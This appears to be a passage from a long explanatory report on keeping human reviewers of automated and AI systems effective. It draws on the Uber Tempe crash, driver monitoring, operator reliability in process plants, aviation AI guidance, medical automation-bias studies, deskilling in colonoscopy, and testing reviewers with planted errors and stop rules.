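| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | | Turns the wheel |

The system detected the pedestrian early enough but never identified that she was crossing the road. Its design did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk, although Uber trained its safety drivers to expect them. Each time the system reclassified her, it discarded the record of her earlier positions and treated her as a new object, even though she was walking steadily across the road.

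Uber had programmed the one-second delay because it feared false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason. The delay applied when avoiding a crash required braking harder than 7 m/s², and the driver got no alert when the delay began. If the system still couldn't avoid the crash after the delay, it would not brake hard to soften the impact. A simple calculation suggests that immediate braking at 7 m/s² would have cut the impact speed from 63 km/h to about 30 km/h.

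The design therefore relied on the safety driver in the situations the system couldn't handle. While the car was moving, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards her phone, which was streaming a television show, once for 26.5 seconds. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to see the pedestrian and start braking.

Uber had also removed or neglected three safeguards:

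- It disabled Volvo's own collision warning and emergency braking during automated driving, because the two sets of radar could interfere and the brakes might receive conflicting commands. In Volvo's simulations, emergency braking avoided the crash in 17 of 20 variations and cut the impact speed to below 16 km/h in the other three. The simulations assumed perfect sensors, but track tests by a British research centre also found that the system avoided the collision or greatly reduced the speed.
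- About five months earlier, it had cut the crew from two people to one, which let it run more cars.
- A camera filmed the driver, but supervisors rarely looked at the video. Uber had caught 18 other drivers breaking its phone rule in the preceding year. The NTSB found no sign that anyone had reviewed this driver's recordings.

The driver had completed the route 73 times in automated mode, and Uber's fleet had covered it about 50,000 times. That record gave her a reason to relax, which Uber should have expected. When Uber resumed testing nine months later, it had restored the second crew member and Volvo's braking and removed the one-second delay. It had also installed a camera system that sounded a chime and notified a supervisor if the driver looked away for several seconds.

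### Driver monitoring in ordinary cars

Many cars on sale steer and brake by themselves but require the driver to watch the road the whole time. In 2024 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers, rated 14 of these partial automation systems on how well they kept drivers attentive. It rated 11 poor, two marginal and one acceptable. The institute also found little evidence that partial automation prevents crashes, unlike automatic emergency braking, which acts only when a crash is close.

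The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, closed an investigation of Tesla's Autopilot the same year. Among 109 crashes with enough data, it found 59 in which the hazard would have been visible for at least five seconds before impact, so the drivers had time to respond but didn't use it. The figures cover only crashes, so they can't show how often drivers took over successfully.

Tesla has since offered a more capable system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which also drives on city streets. In October 2025 NHTSA opened an investigation covering about 2.9 million cars, after 58 reports of traffic violations such as running red lights. NHTSA is examining, among other things, whether drivers had enough warning and time to intervene. A driver who expects the car to stop at a red light may not realise that it won't until it's too late to brake. In August 2025 a Florida jury assigned Tesla a third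 of the blame for a fatal Autopilot crash in 2019, in which the driver was reaching for a dropped phone.

Since July 2026, all new cars sold in the European Union have had to warn distracted drivers. At 50 km/h or more, the warning must come after the driver has looked away, for example down at a phone, for about 3.5 seconds. In Tempe, such a warning would have sounded about 2.5 seconds before impact. The driver would then have had half a second to look up, recognise the danger and brake, based on the NTSB's estimate of the latest point for braking, or nearly a second and a half, based on an estimate that uses stopping distance alone.

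The warning might have done more good earlier in the trip. In the last three minutes she looked down 23 times, and at least one of those glances lasted 6.9 seconds. A system that reported such glances to a supervisor, or ended automated driving after several warnings, could have changed her behaviour before the pedestrian appeared. Even so, a camera can detect whether a driver is looking at the road but not whether the driver is thinking about it.

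### Remote assistance for driverless taxis

Driverless taxis have no one in the driver's seat to take over. Waymo, the largest American operator, has remote assistants who respond to requests from the car, for example by confirming whether a lane is closed. They don't steer or brake, and the car has to avoid collisions by itself. If it can't continue, it stops or pulls over. This avoids handing control to a person in an emergency, but it works only if the car detects that it needs help and can wait safely for a response.

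In February 2026 Waymo told a US senator that it had about 70 remote assistants on duty at any time for about 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. That can be enough on an ordinary day. If each car needed 30 seconds of help an hour, 25 assistants would be busy on average. But if the same problem affected every car, and each needed 30 seconds of help five times an hour, Waymo would need at least 125 assistants.

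On 20 December 2025, a power cut darkened traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's cars can treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes asked a human assistant to confirm. Waymo said its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a surge of these requests caused delays and added to congestion. Some cars stopped in the road and blocked traffic, and Waymo suspended the service. A stopped taxi is usually safe for its passengers but can hold up an ambulance. Waymo later said it would give its cars information about power cuts so that they could act more decisively.

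### How much credit a human response earns

Engineers in chemical plants have long had to estimate how reliably a person will respond to a failure. In layer of protection analysis, they multiply how often a dangerous event begins by each safeguard's chance of failing when needed. The multiplication is valid only if the safeguards fail independently.

The UK's industrial safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), says in its guidance *Control systems* that engineers typically assume an operator in a well-designed system will fail to take the correct action one time in ten. A failure rate of one in 100 may be achievable with exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training, and regular checks on them.

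One in ten is a convention, not a measured constant. IEC (2016), the guidance part of the international standard for safety systems in process plants, describes layer of protection analysis in an "informative" annex, meaning that the method is explained but not required. Under a second HSE document, *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, if a company claims that an alarm and the operator's response together reduce risk by more than a factor of ten, the two count as a safety instrumented system and must meet the stricter standard for one. The document does not specify how reliable an operator is.

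#### Conditions for the credit

*Operator Actions and Interventions In Functional Safety* lists four conditions an operator must meet to earn this credit: the operator must not have caused the problem, must have time to correct it, must have a clear alarm and written steps they have been trained to follow, and must have shown that the response works. The HSE adds that a safety alarm should look different from other alarms, have the highest priority and stay in view while it is active.

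Bridges (2017), a safety consultant, recommends in *Proven Approaches to Ensuring Operators Can Respond to Critical Process Deviations* that the operator be able to finish responding, and be out of danger, within half the time the process takes to become dangerous. If a vessel would burst 30 minutes after the alarm, the operator should need no more than 15. The time allowed should also exceed five minutes for a response from the control room, and ten if someone has to go out into the plant.

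Under this standard, the safety driver in Tempe would get no credit for the two to four seconds available. The comparison is a little unfair, because an operator may have to diagnose an unfamiliar fault, while drivers brake for pedestrians within seconds every day. But those drivers are already driving when the pedestrian appears, and a safety driver first has to take over from the automated system.

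Drills provide evidence that operators respond correctly to alarms. Bridges suggests that validation may require one drill per operator per alarm each year. To show with 95% confidence that operators fail less than one time in ten, a plant needs 29 successful drills in a row, which a team of ten could complete in about three years at that rate. Showing a failure rate below one in 100 would take 299 successful drills, or about 30 years. Operators who expect a drill also probably perform better than those surprised by an alarm in the middle of the night.

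#### One automatic layer and one human layer

Suppose the pressure control on a chemical reactor fails once every ten years. A relief valve then opens to release the pressure, and an alarm tells an operator to shut off the feed. Either response is enough to prevent an explosion. AIChE, the American chemical engineers' institute, gives one in 100 as a screening value for a relief valve's chance of failure. With one in ten for the operator, the expected frequency of an explosion is:

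0.1 per year × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.0001 per year

That is once in 10,000 years. Without the operator it would be once in 1,000.

Now replace the relief valve with an electronic shutdown that also fails one time in 100. The shutdown and the operator's alarm read the same pressure sensor, and a stuck sensor causes half of the shutdown's failures. When the sensor sticks, the shutdown doesn't act and the operator hears no alarm, however well trained. The chance that both layers fail is then:

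0.005 + (0.005 × 0.1) = 0.0055

The first term covers the stuck sensor, which defeats both layers. The second covers the shutdown's other failures, when the operator still has a nine-in-ten chance of responding. The explosion is now expected about once in 1,800 years. The operator, who was supposed to cut the risk to a tenth, cuts it by less than half. More training would hardly help, because even a perfect operator would only reduce the risk to one explosion in 2,000 years. A separate sensor for the alarm would restore most of the benefit.

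Adding a second person can help less than expected for a similar reason. Two operators may share a screen, a training course and a belief that this alarm is usually false, so their misses may not be independent. If each missed one alarm in ten independently, both would miss one in 100. A formula from the Process Improvement Institute, Bridges's consultancy, gives the second person's chance of failing after the first has failed as (1 + p) / 2 when the two depend strongly on each other, where p is the second person's usual chance of failure. With p at 0.1, that chance is 55%, so both miss about one alarm in 18.

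Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the probes that measure airspeed, and the autopilot disconnected because it had lost reliable readings. The same failure left the pilots without reliable readings when they took over. French investigators found that the two co-pilots had not been trained to fly by hand at high altitude in those conditions. One of them pulled the nose up until the aircraft stalled, meaning that its wings lost lift. The crew never recognised the stall, although a warning sounded repeatedly and more than four minutes passed between the autopilot disconnecting and the impact.

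### AI in aircraft and industrial plants

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) classifies AI by how it divides the work with people. EASA (2026) describes four levels, here with invented examples:

| Level | What the AI does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information, with no link to decisions | Sorts old incident reports by topic |
| 1 | Helps a person gather information, analyse it or decide | Suggests airports for a diversion |
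| 2 | Decides or acts under human oversight | Changes course around a storm while a pilot supervises |
| 3 | Operates with little or no human intervention in real time | Lands a cargo drone |

The levels describe how much authority a system has, which only partly determines how dangerous it is. A Level 1 system that recommends an airport with a closed runway can cause more harm than a Level 3 drone flying over an empty field. EASA therefore also wants the evidence for a system to match the safety risk and how heavily people rely on the system.

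The agency states that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough. It suggests that authorities ask whether the expected human role is realistic in both normal and abnormal operations, and how the system handles alerts, override and training. It is less cautious about AI tools that aviation companies use in their own work, which may not need formal approval if someone fully and independently verifies their outputs. This exemption is reasonable if the verification works, but doctors who reviewed AI-drafted messages missed most of the serious errors. A company that relies on the exemption should have to show what share of errors its reviewers catch.

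These ideas are not yet binding rules. In November 2025 EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, which it presents as a response to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Bailey (2025) reported in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* that a second proposal would follow in 2026 to add the framework to the rules for each area of aviation. In June 2026 the agency published a proposed third issue of its guidance on AI.

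In December 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and its counterparts in Australia and other countries published principles for AI in industrial control systems. The agencies ask plant operators to keep people responsible for safety, train staff to question AI outputs, preserve the skills to run the plant manually, and have a way to bypass the AI if it fails. They advise against letting language models make safety decisions.

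In layer of protection analysis, a plant can take credit for an operator's response to an alarm only if that response is independent of the failure that caused the problem. Suppose an AI adjusts a reactor's feed and also tells operators which alarms are probably false. A faulty sensor reading could lead it to raise the pressure and then to tell operators that the resulting alarm is probably false. An operator who follows that advice is no longer an independent layer of protection. To keep the credit, the plant needs an alarm with its own sensor, which the AI can't suppress or label as false, and operators who have practised responding to it without the AI's advice.

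## Keeping reviewers effective through design, workload, skill and testing

The same mistake that sets off an alarm at a plant can also lead an AI to tell operators to ignore it, which disables the safeguard. Doctors face a similar problem when one AI warns them about another's mistakes. These warnings can still help, but how much depends on whether the two systems make the same mistakes.

### Traffic lights on AI advice

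Qazi and colleagues had already found that physicians followed advice containing planted errors even after a 20-hour course on language models. Their study *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tested a change to what physicians saw on screen. In the study, 72 physicians with AI training diagnosed six written cases and could open or ignore advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had planted serious errors in the advice for three of the cases.

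A randomly chosen group also saw two cues: ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, and a traffic light for each case. According to the trial's registration, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 each rate their confidence in the advice. The light is red if their mean rating is below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it is higher but below 100%, and green at 100%.

Physicians who saw the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9). If the whole gain came from the three flawed cases, it was about 15 points in each. But the overall score doesn't separate rejecting wrong advice from accepting right advice, and the trial can't show which of the two cues produced the gain.

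The light fails when the checking models share the first model's error, and GPT-5.1 was checking advice from its own product, ChatGPT. Suppose ChatGPT's usual accuracy is 85%. If GPT-5.1 gives 100% confidence to a wrong ChatGPT answer, the other two models' confidence must average below 77.5% for the light to turn red. Without GPT-5.1's score, an average below 85% would be enough. If all three models give high confidence to the wrong answer, the light turns orange or green, and a physician who had doubts may drop them.

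Shared errors were probably rarer in the trial than they would be in a clinic. The researchers had planted the errors, so GPT-5.1 was checking mistakes it hadn't made and might easily detect.

In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through several AI systems. The best system caught 71 errors, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven that every system missed were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. Adding different models therefore helps a lot, but three of them might still approve advice that leaves out a test the patient needs. Litvak didn't count false alarms, which would also add up when a hospital pools several checkers.

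### Formats of explanation

Showing reviewers the AI's reasoning might also help them catch more errors. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 101 American radiologists, who each diagnosed 20 published cases from a short text and at least one scan. A control group had no AI. The others had advice from GPT-4, an older model, in one of three formats: a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with a short justification for each, or one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

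Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were right 12.2 percentage points more often than the control group (95% interval 5.3 to 19.2). The gains from the single diagnosis (5.0 points) and the list (2.5 points) could be due to chance.

| Format | AI's diagnosis right | Radiologists followed it when right | Radiologists followed it when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single diagnosis | 75% | 81–90% | 25–31% |
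| List of five (first on the list) | 65% | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 91–94% | 30% |

(The ranges depend on whether the explanation was itself correct.)

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that seeing the AI's reasoning helps radiologists identify errors. Their figures show this benefit over the list but not over the single diagnosis, where radiologists followed wrong advice about as often as they did with step-by-step reasoning. Step-by-step reasoning seems to have outperformed the single diagnosis because the AI was right more often and radiologists accepted more of its right answers. Step-by-step reasoning still had an advantage after a statistical adjustment for the AI's accuracy. However, the AI was wrong on only four to seven cases in each format, too few to settle how well radiologists catch errors.

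The poor result for the list is surprising, because doctors are trained to consider several diagnoses. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five looks complete and discourages people from thinking of a sixth. The radiologists rated the formats about equally helpful, so a hospital can't find the best one by asking its staff. GPT-4 alone did better than every group of radiologists, so none of the formats produced complementarity.

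### Workload and alert fatigue

Explanations and warnings also give reviewers more to read. *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI* (Bang, 2026) reviewed 21 studies in which 2,885 health professionals rated their workload or burnout on standard questionnaires. Thirteen concerned AI scribes, which generally reduced workload and burnout. In three of these, the odds of burnout roughly halved, but most users were volunteers, and the likely change in those odds at another hospital ranges from a large fall to a large rise.

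Tools that interrupt doctors or mark up images did less well. When a children's emergency department introduced a sepsis alert, staff's average workload score rose from 43 to 57 out of 100. At a German hospital, an AI for prostate scans did not significantly change radiologists' workload scores, but their reading time rose from 15.7 to 23.1 minutes. However, two decision aids reduced workload in simulations.

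None of the 21 studies used a validated measure of how much effort people spent checking the AI. A lower workload score can therefore mean either that an AI scribe saved a doctor typing or that the doctor stopped reading its drafts carefully.

Alert fatigue is the tendency to respond to fewer alerts, including real ones, after many false alarms. Because of it, a less sensitive alarm can work better. Suppose a ward gets 80 alerts a day, 8 of them real, and staff act on half of them, reaching four patients who need help. If the hospital raises the threshold, the ward gets 25 alerts, 6 of them real. If staff now act on 90% of them, they reach between five and six patients and respond to about 23 alerts a day instead of 40. The hospital should test whether staff respond more often before it raises the threshold, because otherwise the change only loses two real alerts a day.

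#### Capping the number of cases

In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), Faas, Kerstan and colleagues gave small groups of computer scientists and psychologists 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 student answers, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Participants often tried to check every answer, but found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about looking for the AI's typical mistakes or settling borderline cases. The workshops didn't show which approach catches more errors, but bored and frustrated reviewers are unlikely to stay careful for years.

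Naito (2026), in *The Supervision Paradox*, proposes hard caps on each reviewer's daily cases, a ban on approving cases in batches, and compulsory rotation between types of task. Naito argues that AI output will outgrow what people can check, so organisations have to slow the AI to the reviewers' pace where errors have severe consequences. Naito presents theory but no new data, and limits the argument to work that no mechanical test can verify.

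A cap can require one reviewer or dozens, depending on the caseload. At three minutes a case and five hours of review a day, each reviewer could handle 100 cases a day. One person could review the invented bank's 12,000 refusals a year in 120 working days. Cigna's doctors denied 300,000 claims in two months, which would have taken about 70 full-time reviewers at that rate. The cap also needs a rule for the cases above it, because letting those decisions take effect without review would only change which errors the organisation misses.

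The EU lets airport baggage screeners inspect X-ray images for only 20 minutes at a time, according to the thesis *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*, although researchers know little about how performance changes over a session. CASRA (2018), a Swiss research centre for airport security, describes a study in which busy screeners began to detect fewer prohibited items after ten minutes. The initial drop was only 2%, but the decline then accelerated.

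### Why rare errors are harder to spot

People miss more targets when targets are rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* recounts an experiment in which Wolfe and colleagues had volunteers search images for an object. The volunteers missed 7% of the objects when 50% of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Trained radiologists and airport screeners also miss more targets when they are rare, and *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* describes the effect as particularly stubborn.

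One explanation is that people change how much evidence they demand. A screener who has found nothing in the last thousand bags expects to find nothing in the next one, and will want a clearer sign of a knife before stopping it. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, analyse the problem as a shift of this kind. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, instead attribute most misses to lost attention, based on an experiment with 60 members of the public. If lost attention is the main cause, breaks and shorter sessions should help. More frequent targets might help under either explanation.

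The same effect probably makes published catch rates higher than those in routine work. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a mammogram experiment in which 30% of the AI's suggestions in the main set were wrong. In the traffic-light trial, half the advice was wrong. A radiologist whose AI is wrong once in 100 scans has much less reason to expect an error in the next one.

Improving an AI can therefore lower its reviewers' catch rate. The earlier calculation assumed that reviewers caught 60% of errors and wrongly changed 2% of correct outputs, however good the AI was. Suppose instead that when the AI improves and is wrong in only 1% of cases, reviewers demand more evidence before changing an output, so they catch 45% of errors and wrongly change 1% of correct outputs. In 10,000 cases, they miss 55 errors and introduce 99. The total of 154 is lower than the 238 in the earlier calculation,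 though still higher than the AI's 100 without review. But 55 of the AI's own errors now get through instead of 40, and those may be the dangerous ones.

### Skills after months with AI

Reviewers also need to be able to do the work without the AI. The best-known evidence that they may lose this ability comes from Budzyń and colleagues' study of colonoscopy at four Polish centres. In a colonoscopy, doctors examine the bowel with a camera and look for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. In late 2021 the centres introduced an AI that marks suspicious spots on the video, then used it for some examinations but not others, depending on the date.

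Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, summarises the results. Budzyń and colleagues compared only examinations without AI, from the three months before its introduction and the three months after:

| Examinations without AI | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 795 | 648 |
| Found at least one adenoma | 28.4% | 22.4% |
| Adenomas per examination | 0.54 | 0.43 |
| Advanced adenomas per examination | 0.062 | 0.063 |
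| Examinations that found cancer | 6 | 8 |

The fall of 6.0 percentage points in the detection rate (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5) is unlikely to be due to chance. It is striking because the 19 doctors averaged 28 years' experience. Detection of advanced adenomas didn't fall, but these were so rare that the study could have missed a change of almost half.

Patients weren't randomly assigned to the two periods, so the groups may have differed. But the later group had more men, who tend to have more adenomas, and that should have raised the rate. Workload is a more plausible explanation. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London points out in Science Media Centre España's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) that the total number of colonoscopies, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. Hurried doctors may have inspected the bowel less thoroughly, but the study didn't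 report how long they took.

Osmani also doubts that such experienced doctors could lose a skill in three months, and suggests they may only have changed their habits. Budzyń and a co-author, Romańczyk, told GI & Hepatology News that the drop appeared in several centres and among most of the doctors, and called it "a genuine change in behavior". But the doctors averaged only about 34 examinations each in the later period, too few to say much about any individual doctor.

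#### The Norwegian follow-up

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. They counted examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 mm, a simpler measure that doesn't need a laboratory:

| Found a polyp of 5 mm or more | Before AI | With AI | After removing AI |
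|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The AI helped only the less experienced doctors, and neither group was clearly better or worse afterwards than before. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error includes a fall of about five points, so the study doesn't rule out a loss nearly as large as the Polish one. Pedersen and colleagues also cite a three-year Japanese study by Okumura and colleagues in which detection without AI did not decline, although doctors might have improved over three years anyway.

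The Norwegian doctors had stopped using AI when Pedersen and colleagues tested them again, while the Polish doctors were still using it in their other examinations. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may disappear once doctors stop using AI. An earlier study found that doctors' eyes travel less across the screen when the AI is on, and this habit could explain a loss if it carries over to examinations without AI. The Polish situation is more important for a hospital, because when a server fails, the doctors who have to manage without AI are those who had been using it until then.

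The World Economic Forum article recommends structured practice without AI, much as pilots must regularly fly without the autopilot. This is sensible but may not be enough. Doctors in the Polish study did about 47% of their later colonoscopies without AI, far more practice than most employers would schedule, and their detection rate still fell. If the AI caused the fall, unaided practice alone didn't prevent it. Hospitals should therefore measure performance in the practice sessions and give doctors the results.

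### Planted errors

Airports have long used threat image projection to test screeners on the job. The X-ray machine occasionally adds a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb to the picture of a real passenger's bag. The machine shows that the threat was fake if the screener stops the bag, and reports a miss if the screener lets it pass. Because real bombs are so rare, supervisors need these added images to measure the catch rate, and screeners need them to see threats more often and learn how they are doing.

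A bank can test its loan officers the same way, by inserting invented applications in which the AI's recommendation is wrong. A hospital can put old scans with known diagnoses into the radiologist's queue under invented names, with a wrong AI result attached. The software has to withdraw each planted case before anyone acts on it. Reviewers should know that the tests exist but not which cases are tests.

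Suppose a reviewer catches 18 of 30 planted errors. The catch rate is 60%, but a sample of 30 leaves a wide margin. The Wilson interval, which works well for small samples, is

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where p is the observed rate, n the number of planted errors and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With p at 0.6 and n at 30, the interval runs from 42% to 75%. A colleague who caught 22 of 30 might be better or might have been luckier. To measure one person's catch rate to within five points, the employer needs about 370 planted errors. At two a day, that takes most of a working year.

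The test also needs correct outputs, to measure the false override rate. Suppose the same reviewer wrongly changes 6 of 300 outputs that experts have confirmed as correct, a rate of 2% with an interval from 0.9% to 4.3%. Using the earlier calculation with these rates, review reduces the number of errors only if the AI is wrong in more than about 3.2% of cases. But that threshold could be as low as 1.2% or as high as 9.2% if both rates lie at the ends of their intervals. If the AI is wrong in 4% of cases, the employer still can't tell whether this reviewer reduces errors.

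For this reason, *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* recommends combining enough data before judging anyone, and drawing the threats from a large library that represents what screeners need to find. Pooling results across a team gives an answer sooner. Results from ten reviewers who each see 37 planted errors can show how well the team does, but the average may hide one person who catches almost nothing.

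#### Planted errors can be too easy

False threat images don't always look realistic, and planted AI errors have the same problem. *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (2026) tested automatic checks on an AI that answers questions from databases. Checks that relied on an AI judge blocked 70% to 90% of planted errors, but the system as a whole blocked only 43.7% of the wrong answers the AI produced itself. The checkers were software, so the gap may differ for people. But a tenfold overdose that a researcher typed in may well be easier to notice than a plausible-looking mistake that the AI made itself.

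The best planted errors are therefore real ones, collected from complaints, audits and earlier disagreements between reviewers and the AI. These sources miss errors that nobody noticed, so the test should also include other kinds, especially omissions. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), which tests AI systems that check scientific papers, offers a useful design. It plants subtle, clear and blatant errors, puts only a few in each altered copy of a paper, and includes a clean copy of every paper to count false alarms.

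Few organisations publish such tests of their human reviewers. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes them for the companies that build the most advanced AI, and reports that none of these companies has published a comparable test.

### Why override rates don't measure quality

Most organisations already record how often reviewers change the AI's output, and it is tempting to use that figure instead of planting errors. Suppose two reviewers each see 1,000 outputs, 40 of them wrong, and both change 42:

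| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| Wrong outputs corrected | 30 of 40 | 6 of 40 |
| Correct outputs spoiled | 12 of 960 | 36 of 960 |
| Errors after review | 22 | 70 |

Reviewer A nearly halves the AI's errors and Reviewer B adds 30, but they have the same override rate, so the rate can't show which of them is improving the results. Setting a target for overrides makes the rate even less informative, because the easiest way for reviewers to reach it is to change a few outputs at random. A shift in the rate is still a useful warning that something has changed.

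### A test before launch and a rule for stopping

Planted errors can also show, before an organisation relies on human review, whether that review works. A useful test would include:

- the people who will do the job, with their usual screen, caseload and time limit
- real past errors, omissions and correct outputs, with enough cases from groups for which the AI is known to be weak
- a comparison of the AI alone, the reviewers alone and the two together
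- catch rates and false override rates, with errors weighted by the harm they would do
- a pass mark that the organisation sets before anyone sees the results

The pass mark should apply to the lower end of the interval, since a good average from a few cases is weak evidence. If the organisation wants to be confident that reviewers catch at least half of the AI's errors, catching 18 out of 30 fails, while 60 out of 100, the same rate, just passes. If one case in 50 contains an error, a test with 100 errors needs 5,000 cases. At three minutes each, that takes 250 hours, or 25 hours for each of ten reviewers. A higher share of errors would shorten the test but would probably make the reviewers look better than they are.

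A stop rule states in advance which result triggers action, who must act, what happens to the work in the meantime, and what conditions must be met before the system restarts. For example, the organisation could plant 100 errors across the team each month and act if reviewers catch fewer than 50. If the true catch rate has fallen to 40%, the rule has about a 97% chance of triggering in a given month. If the rate is still 60%, the chance of a false alarm is 1.7% each month, or about 18% over a year. Some events, such as a serious injury or an untested vendor update, should trigger action without waiting for the monthly count.

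The right response depends on what has failed. If the AI has become less accurate, the organisation should suspend it or restrict its use. If the AI is as accurate as before but reviewers catch fewer of its errors, the organisation would do better to shorten review sessions, assign fewer cases or add a second reader than to switch the AI off, which may do more harm than good. It should also withdraw any permission the AI was given because reviewers could catch its mistakes. If reviewers are wrongly overriding correct outputs, a second person can confirm each override before it takes effect.

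Suspending the AI also requires another way to do its work. A hospital that plans to return to unaided reading needs enough radiologists on the rota and recent evidence that they can still read scans without the AI. It should rehearse the switch before launch, because a manager who discovers a staff shortage during a failure will be tempted to leave the AI running.
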